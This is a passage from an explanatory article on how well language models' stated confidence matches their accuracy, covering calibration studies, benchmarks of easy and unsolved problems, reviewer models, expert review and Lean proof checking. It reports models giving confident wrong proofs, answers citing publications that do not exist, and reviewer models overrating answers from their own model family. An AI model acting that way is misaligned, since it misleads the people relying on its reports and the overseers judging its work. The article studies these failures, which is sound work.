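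Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are too sure of their answers to hard questions and not sure enough of their answers to easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for this effect on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan of analysis before seeing the results.

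On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the direction of the error depended on the test. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on school science and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Only Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was overconfident on the easy sets too.

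Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers made a new one, LifeEval, that changes little else. Each question works as follows:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and the age they have already reached, and a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
2. The model predicts the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the true age falls within the margin.
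3. The researchers calculate the real probability from US government life tables and compare it with the stated one.

The measure of difficulty was the best possible guess's chance of success. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who is already 80, and guessing within one year is hard for someone much younger. With a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability of success was 34%, while the true probability was 10%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%.

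This design avoids several problems with HLE. It doesn't select questions based on whether models fail them. The answer key is a probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome, so the researchers can measure the error in each stated confidence without grouping answers. The prompt contains the information that makes a question hard.

| LifeEval average | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
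|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54% | 54% | 4% | 0.17 points |
| Six chat models | 53% | 67% | 15% | 0.73 points |

If a model's confidence did not vary at all with difficulty, its value in the last column would be about 1. Claude Haiku 3's value was 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with the margin, even though the prompt stated it. DeepSeek-R1's value was 0.05, which means it showed almost no hard-easy effect. The effect was small enough in the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to suggest that better models can largely avoid it when the difficulty is visible.

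The study has weaknesses. Michael and colleagues analysed only questions to which every model gave a readable answer, which cut the law school set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". The models' uncertainty may have been best justified in these replies, so leaving them out could exaggerate overconfidence. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the life tables may have been in some models' training data.

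### How much of it is a statistical artefact

Ido Erev and colleagues argued in the psychology literature in 1994 that the hard-easy effect can be explained without any special bias, and Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation. In this explanation, difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through an imperfect impression of difficulty, so confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

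This effect can be strong, as in a hypothetical example where a model answers 900 questions, 300 each of three kinds. It recognises the kind half the time and then gives its true chance of being right on that kind. Otherwise, it gives its average accuracy across all the questions, which is 60%.

| Kind of question | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
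| Medium | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Hard | 30% | 45% | +15 points |

Sorted by difficulty, the answers show a clear hard-easy effect. But sorted by confidence, they show none:

- Of the 150 answers at 90%, 135 are right.
- Of the 600 answers at 60%, 360 are right.
- Of the 150 answers at 30%, 45 are right.

The model is perfectly calibrated. It looks overconfident on hard questions only because someone who knows which ones are hard has separated them from the rest. HLE's filter is a similar but more severe form of selection, because it picks questions the models actually got wrong.

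The artefact can't explain all of the results. In the example, errors in each direction cancel out, but the 11 models were overconfident by nine points on average. Michael and colleagues attribute part of this overconfidence to including difficult questions, and a different mix of questions would have produced a different average. Yet Claude Haiku 3 had clear information about the difficulty of every LifeEval question and barely used it, which noise is unlikely to explain.

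The artefact still affects the person asking. A mathematician who asks the example model only hard questions will see 45% confidence and 30% accuracy, and has good reason to discount the model's stated confidence.

Models taking a graduate economics exam had this kind of partial sense of difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate how hard each task was and compared the ratings with their results. Accuracy was about 67% in each of the two quarters of tasks rated easiest, 59% in the next quarter and 38% in the hardest. The ratings identified the hardest tasks but were otherwise weak predictors of success. Adding a red herring, an irrelevant detail that invites a wrong approach, hurt performance most on problems that the models had rated as easy.

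### Unreliable answers to simple questions

While HLE tests models at the edge of human knowledge, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they also give wrong answers to easy questions. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

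The prompts come in families of four close variants, to test whether a model that solves a task once can do so every time. The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They succeeded at least once in four attempts in every family, but on all four in only 86% of families on average. These models evidently could do the tasks but sometimes failed.

Multiplying probabilities explains much of the drop from about 97% to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four attempts in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The 86% figure is still the one that matters for a program that has to complete several such steps without a person checking them.

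Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that models got wrong, though much less strictly than HLE. A seed prompt had to produce at least one wrong answer from five models that each tried it four times. Even if every model were right 97% of the time, a prompt would have about a 46% chance of passing this filter. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong, so the same kind of selection will keep that benchmark difficult.

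Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did on text. If a model miscounts the mugs at the start, its answer can be wrong even when every later step is correct.

Humanity's First Exam records no stated confidence, so it can't show how many of these mistakes were confident errors. Han and colleagues' GSM8K results give some idea for easy mathematics. o1 stated 100% confidence on almost every problem and got 3.6% of them wrong. Its calibration error was only 4%, even though nearly all of its wrong answers were given at full confidence. Faulty answer keys and grading account for some of those wrong answers.

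## Catching errors when the answer is not known

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems with known answers, to stay hard for longer than ordinary exams. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Test makers who want harder mathematics are turning to unsolved problems.

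An unsolved problem has no answer key, so testers need other ways to find out whether a model's answer is wrong. They can ask the model again, ask a second model, ask experts, or have a computer check a formal proof. These checks are listed from weakest to strongest, and formal proof checking, the strongest, works on the fewest questions.

### Asking the model again

The easiest check is to ask the model the same question several times. A model that is guessing will often give different answers, so disagreement is a warning. The comparison has to be based on meaning rather than wording, because "24.8" and "24.8 million Btu" are the same answer.

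Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described a measure for this, *semantic entropy*, in *Nature*, in 2024. A language model sorts the replies into groups that mean the same thing, and the measure is

−Σ *p* × log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of replies in each group. Suppose a model answers the set theory question about AC(*n*) ten times, and says 4 six times, 2 three times and 6 once. Its semantic entropy is 1.30. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 3.32.

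In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Their questions included trivia, biomedical facts and school-level word problems, all much easier than HLE. Kalai and colleagues also used short facts to test their answer-twice safeguard.

Repetition misses any error that the model makes every time. A model that recalls the familiar result about random walks may choose option A on the graph question in all ten attempts, and its semantic entropy will be zero. Errors like this are probably common on expert-level questions, since GPT-4o and o1 repeated most of their failures on HLE. (They may have given different wrong answers the second time, which a check for agreement would catch.)

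Rewording a question catches some errors that repeating it misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a "semantic illusion" as a wrong answer that becomes right on at least one rewording that adds no hint. Without an answer key, the tester can see that the answers differ but not which is right. The paper uses "confabulation" for a question that the model gets wrong in every wording without expressing doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that change from one attempt to the next, so a claim that a method detects confabulations could have two nearly opposite meanings.

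### Asking a second model

A reviewer model can look for mistakes that the first model repeats. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea as part of a benchmark of 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million unanswered questions. They cut these to 33,916 using rules about age, views and votes, because a question that has gone unanswered for two years despite many readers is probably hard. Models then removed questions that seemed vague, easy or impossible to settle, leaving 7,685, from which people chose the final 500. Most are about mathematics and science, but some concern history, mythology or half-remembered science fiction.

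The researchers couldn't measure a reviewer's accuracy on questions with no known answers, so they used HLE as a stand-in. Five models supplied 500 answers, and the reviewers judged them without seeing the answer key. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reviewer | Answers approved | Of those, right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple request | 445 | 59 | 13% |
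| o3, simple request | 246 | 51 | 21% |
| o3, five reviews, majority approves | 143 | 37 | 26% |
| o3, five reviews, all approve | 34 | 9 | 26% |
| o3, three-stage review | 71 | 22 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, three-stage review, both approve | 40 | 16 | 40% |

In the three-stage review, the model first infers what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the actual question. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct. It repeats each stage three times, and the answer passes only if the model approves it every time.

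Only about 65 of the 500 answers (13%) were right, so Claude's approval on a simple request was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Requiring all five of o3's reviews to approve an answer, instead of a majority, cut the approvals from 143 to 34 but left the share of approved answers that were right at 26%. Adding a second company's model seems to have helped more, although with only 40 approvals the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. A few approved answers that HLE's key marks wrong may also be correct.

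Nie and colleagues argue that models are better at checking answers than at producing them, noting that o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. This comparison makes the reviewers look better than they are, because when most answers are wrong, a reviewer that rejects everything is usually right. On the 500 answers in the table, that reviewer would have been 87% accurate, slightly better than the two-model review at 85%.

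The chance that an approved answer is right also depends on how often the answering model is right. The two-model review approved about 25% of the right answers and 5.5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if half of all answers were right, 82% of approved answers would be right. If only 2% of all answers were right, 8% of approved answers would be.

Answers to 144 of the 500 unsolved questions passed the three-stage review. Experts or the people who asked them checked the answers to 91 of these questions and found ten (11%) correct. Many of the wrong answers cited publications that do not exist, which the reviewer had not detected.

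Reviewer models can also overrate answers from their own model family. With simple prompts, Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's reasoning models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated those of all the models. The three-stage review removed most of this bias. But the ranking of the answering models varied erratically between reviewers, so Nie and colleagues rank models only by the number of questions that people have confirmed as solved.

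### Asking experts

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has experts read models' proofs in full. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but not yet published the solutions. A model's proof may differ from the human one, so the reviewers have to follow its argument.

In the first round, in February 2026, models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently gave proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that by June the best model was right on six or seven of ten.

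In the third round, in October, each system had 24 hours and no human help. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes double-blind refereeing with separate scores for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. About 30 reviewers met for two days to grade the solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine for $1,888. First Proof (2026) also deducted points for wrong proofs, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they were unsure. Even so, every submission from the system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, contained major errors.

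Experts can miss mistakes too, especially in long or unfamiliar arguments. OpenAI attempted the February problems and, after consulting experts, considered at least six of its proofs likely to be correct. Other mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of them.

Checking an older proof took far longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that twelve referees worked on it for four years and declared themselves 99% sure. Nobody could test the calibration of that confidence on a single proof. Hales then had a computer check the argument, which took from 2003 to 2014.

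Models now write proofs faster than experts can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that covered 372 long-standing problems. First Proof's review took about 60 reviewer-days for at most 50 solutions, so reviewing OpenAI's manuscripts with the same care would take nearly 900 reviewer-days. Many of the manuscripts are also over 100 pages long. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that only 127 of the 372 solutions came with code that a computer could check. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had such code.

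OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and instructed it in the prompt to present a full solution even if a problem was open. That instruction discourages abstention, whereas AA-Omniscience encourages it. OpenAI has not published the model's responses to the problems it failed to solve, so outsiders can't count its confident errors.

### Checking a proof by computer

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check a proof of any length. A person or a model writes both the theorem and the proof as code. One part of Lean expands this code into elementary steps, and a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from the previous ones and a few basic axioms. Because the kernel is small, programmers have rewritten it in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

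A model that writes proofs in Lean gets an error message as soon as a step fails. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, uses these messages to try again. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system solved nine of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (about 3%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers (about 9%). These success rates are low, but when the system failed, it had no accepted proof, so a reader can't mistake the failure for an answer.

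The most famous test of this method came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and it has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* quotes no reader who had followed it, since Alpöge said a printed version would be too long for any human to check. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge also said that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

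The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) They had checked four things:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had chosen the wording.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it without errors and produced the same file.
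3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nobody had to know how sure Claude was, or how sure Alpöge was. If Claude had stated 20% confidence or 100%, the checks would have come out the same.

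### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks the statement it receives, which may differ from the one people intended. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* describes two cases of this from a study in which a team from Princeton and Rutgers had a model attempt open conjectures and put its solutions into Lean.

One conjecture, L2, was about an equation in which a quantity is raised to an adjustable power *a*. It stated that unless *a* lies between −2/3 and −1/3, every solution of a certain kind must be quadratic. If *a* is 0, the quantity is always 1 and the equation holds for any function, so the model offered one containing *x*⁴ as a counterexample. The proof is correct, but the conjecture was meant to exclude *a* = 0. In the other case, L30, the written version had left out the condition that the objects must be built from whole-number layers, and the model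 used fractional ones.

To guard against such slips, the team had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the original English text. This check caught two errors in earlier drafts. But it passed all 13 final files as faithful, including those for L2 and L30, presumably because the conditions were already missing from the English text. People found the omissions and counted L2 and L30 as failures.

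A formal proof can also depend on unproved assumptions. Mathlib lacks many of the tools of geometric analysis, the field the conjectures came from, so for the harder results the team entered some known geometric facts as assumptions. The certificates for those results guarantee only that the results follow from the assumptions.

A correct formal proof may not support the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a formal proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper still has to check the written argument separately.

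### One hundred conjectures

The Princeton and Rutgers study was mainly about the model's forecasts. On August 12, 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one, and it stated a probability for every conjecture. By September 1 it had attempted all 100, using web search, calculations and parallel copies of itself. A separate copy checked each claimed solution before the researchers accepted it.

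An audit then excluded 13 of the conjectures:

- Eight were no longer open when the model gave its probabilities. The model had solved two of them itself while making the list, and other people had published solutions to six.
- Two were L2 and L30, which the model solved only as written.
- Three did not make a clear claim that could be true or false.

Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine. Its mean stated chance of success was 0.617, and the observed rate was 0.103.

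| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solutions expected | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 22 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 12 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 12 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351. If the model had stated 10% every time, each of the nine successes would have added (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and each of the 78 failures 0.1² = 0.01. The total would have been 7.29 + 0.78 = 8.07, for a Brier score of 8.07 / 87 ≈ 0.093, roughly a quarter of the actual score.

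Nearly all of the difference comes from the forecasts being too high overall. They exceeded the outcomes by 0.513 on average, and the square of that gap, 0.264, accounts for three-quarters of the Brier score. Subtracting 51 points from every forecast would have lowered the score to about 0.087. That is only about 0.006 better than forecasting 10% for every problem, so the model gained little from giving easier and harder problems different forecasts.

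The comparison with 10% relies on hindsight, since nobody knew the success rate in advance. The instructions also ruled out estimates that low, because the model could list only problems it rated at 50% or higher. A well-calibrated model would have had to reply that it could not find 100 such problems. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from the model filling the requested list, and the hard-easy effect would predict some more on problems this difficult.

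The evidence that the model could rank the problems is weaker than its AUROC of 0.71 suggests. Several solutions used the same idea. Three came from one group of linked conjectures and two from another, so the nine solutions represent about six separate successes. When the researchers allowed for such links, using a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the AUROC could have been anywhere from 0.41 to 0.91, a range that includes chance (0.5). Also, eight of the nine solutions were to lesser-known conjectures. The model may also have spent more effort on some problems than on others, which could have affected the ranking.

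### A forecast and a finished answer

The study measured forecasts of whether the model could solve a problem, whereas in HLE models estimate the probability that an answer they have already given is right. Either estimate can be wrong when the other is not. For example, a student who expects to pass an exam, but finds the questions too hard and hands in a blank page, has made an overconfident forecast without giving any wrong answers.

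ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did much the same. For 75 of the 87 conjectures, it made partial progress and claimed no solution. For example, it had given an 85% chance to L32, a conjecture about a curved surface, but it reduced the problem to two simpler conditions, could not prove them, and left the conjecture open. The 51-point gap between forecasts and results is therefore not a rate of confident errors. Measuring that rate would require the model's confidence in each finished proof before any check and the number of proofs that the checking copy rejected, and the researchers report neither.

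An overconfident forecast wastes a mathematician's time on a hopeless problem, while a confident wrong proof can end up in someone else's work.

### Open problems that a program can mark

Epoch AI's successor to the FrontierMath exams is a set of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check without an answer key. This works because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, few people could immediately name two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. For each problem, a custom program checks whether the object a model constructs has the required properties.

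Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians proposed the problems and a three-person editorial board chose among them. Even the lowest of the four grades of importance, "moderately interesting", requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that two independent teams have worked on it. Epoch AI gives each model four attempts at each problem. It tests the programs that check answers on problem variants with known solutions, and a mathematician confirms any success before it counts. Epoch AI removes solved problems from the set, so models receive no percentage score.

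This method leaves out most of mathematics. The problems ask for a concrete object or procedure, and they come mainly from number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Often a program can check an object that the model constructs but not a correct argument that no such object exists. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept. A failure on one of those is weak evidence about the model, and a confident "no such object exists" might be right. Some programs also accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof.

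Lean can check a proof or a disproof, so a benchmark can use problems whose answers are not known. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 of Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Astra had already solved nearly all of Tier 4, where the answers are known, so the change to unknown answers left much more room for improvement.

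Fixing the list of problems in advance also makes the failures visible. Companies tend to announce the open problems their models solve without mentioning the rest, and Adamczewski and Bloom call such results a numerator without a denominator. Low scores still don't measure confident errors, because a model fails whether it submits a false proof or nothing at all.

Epoch AI chose custom programs over Lean for its other set partly to separate skill in mathematics from skill in writing Lean. A model might solve a problem but be unable to express the solution in Lean, and nobody can predict how much work that translation will take when the solution is unknown.

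### Questions that no program can check

Formal proof covers mathematics and some neighbouring fields. Engineers use the same approach to confirm that chip designs work, and French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. Coverage within mathematics is uneven but growing. Algebraic geometry was a large gap until November 2026, when the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had turned a standard reference work of about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*).

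Medicine, biology, chemistry, history and law have no equivalent to proof checkers such as Lean. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it can't establish whether a drug lowers blood pressure or when a Palmyrene tombstone was carved. In physics, a program can check a derivation, but only an experiment can show whether its starting equations describe the world.

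Some questions outside mathematics can be checked easily in another way. The Stack Exchange questions that Nie and colleagues collected include requests to identify a novel from fragments of its plot, and a person who read the book years ago will often recognise the right title. The researchers therefore invite the original askers to judge the answers.

For most research questions in these fields, though, model review can only help experts choose which answers to check first, and they may need new evidence to judge those answers. If no anatomist had ever counted the tendons that a hummingbird's sesamoid supports, experts would have to dissect the bird to check a model's count.
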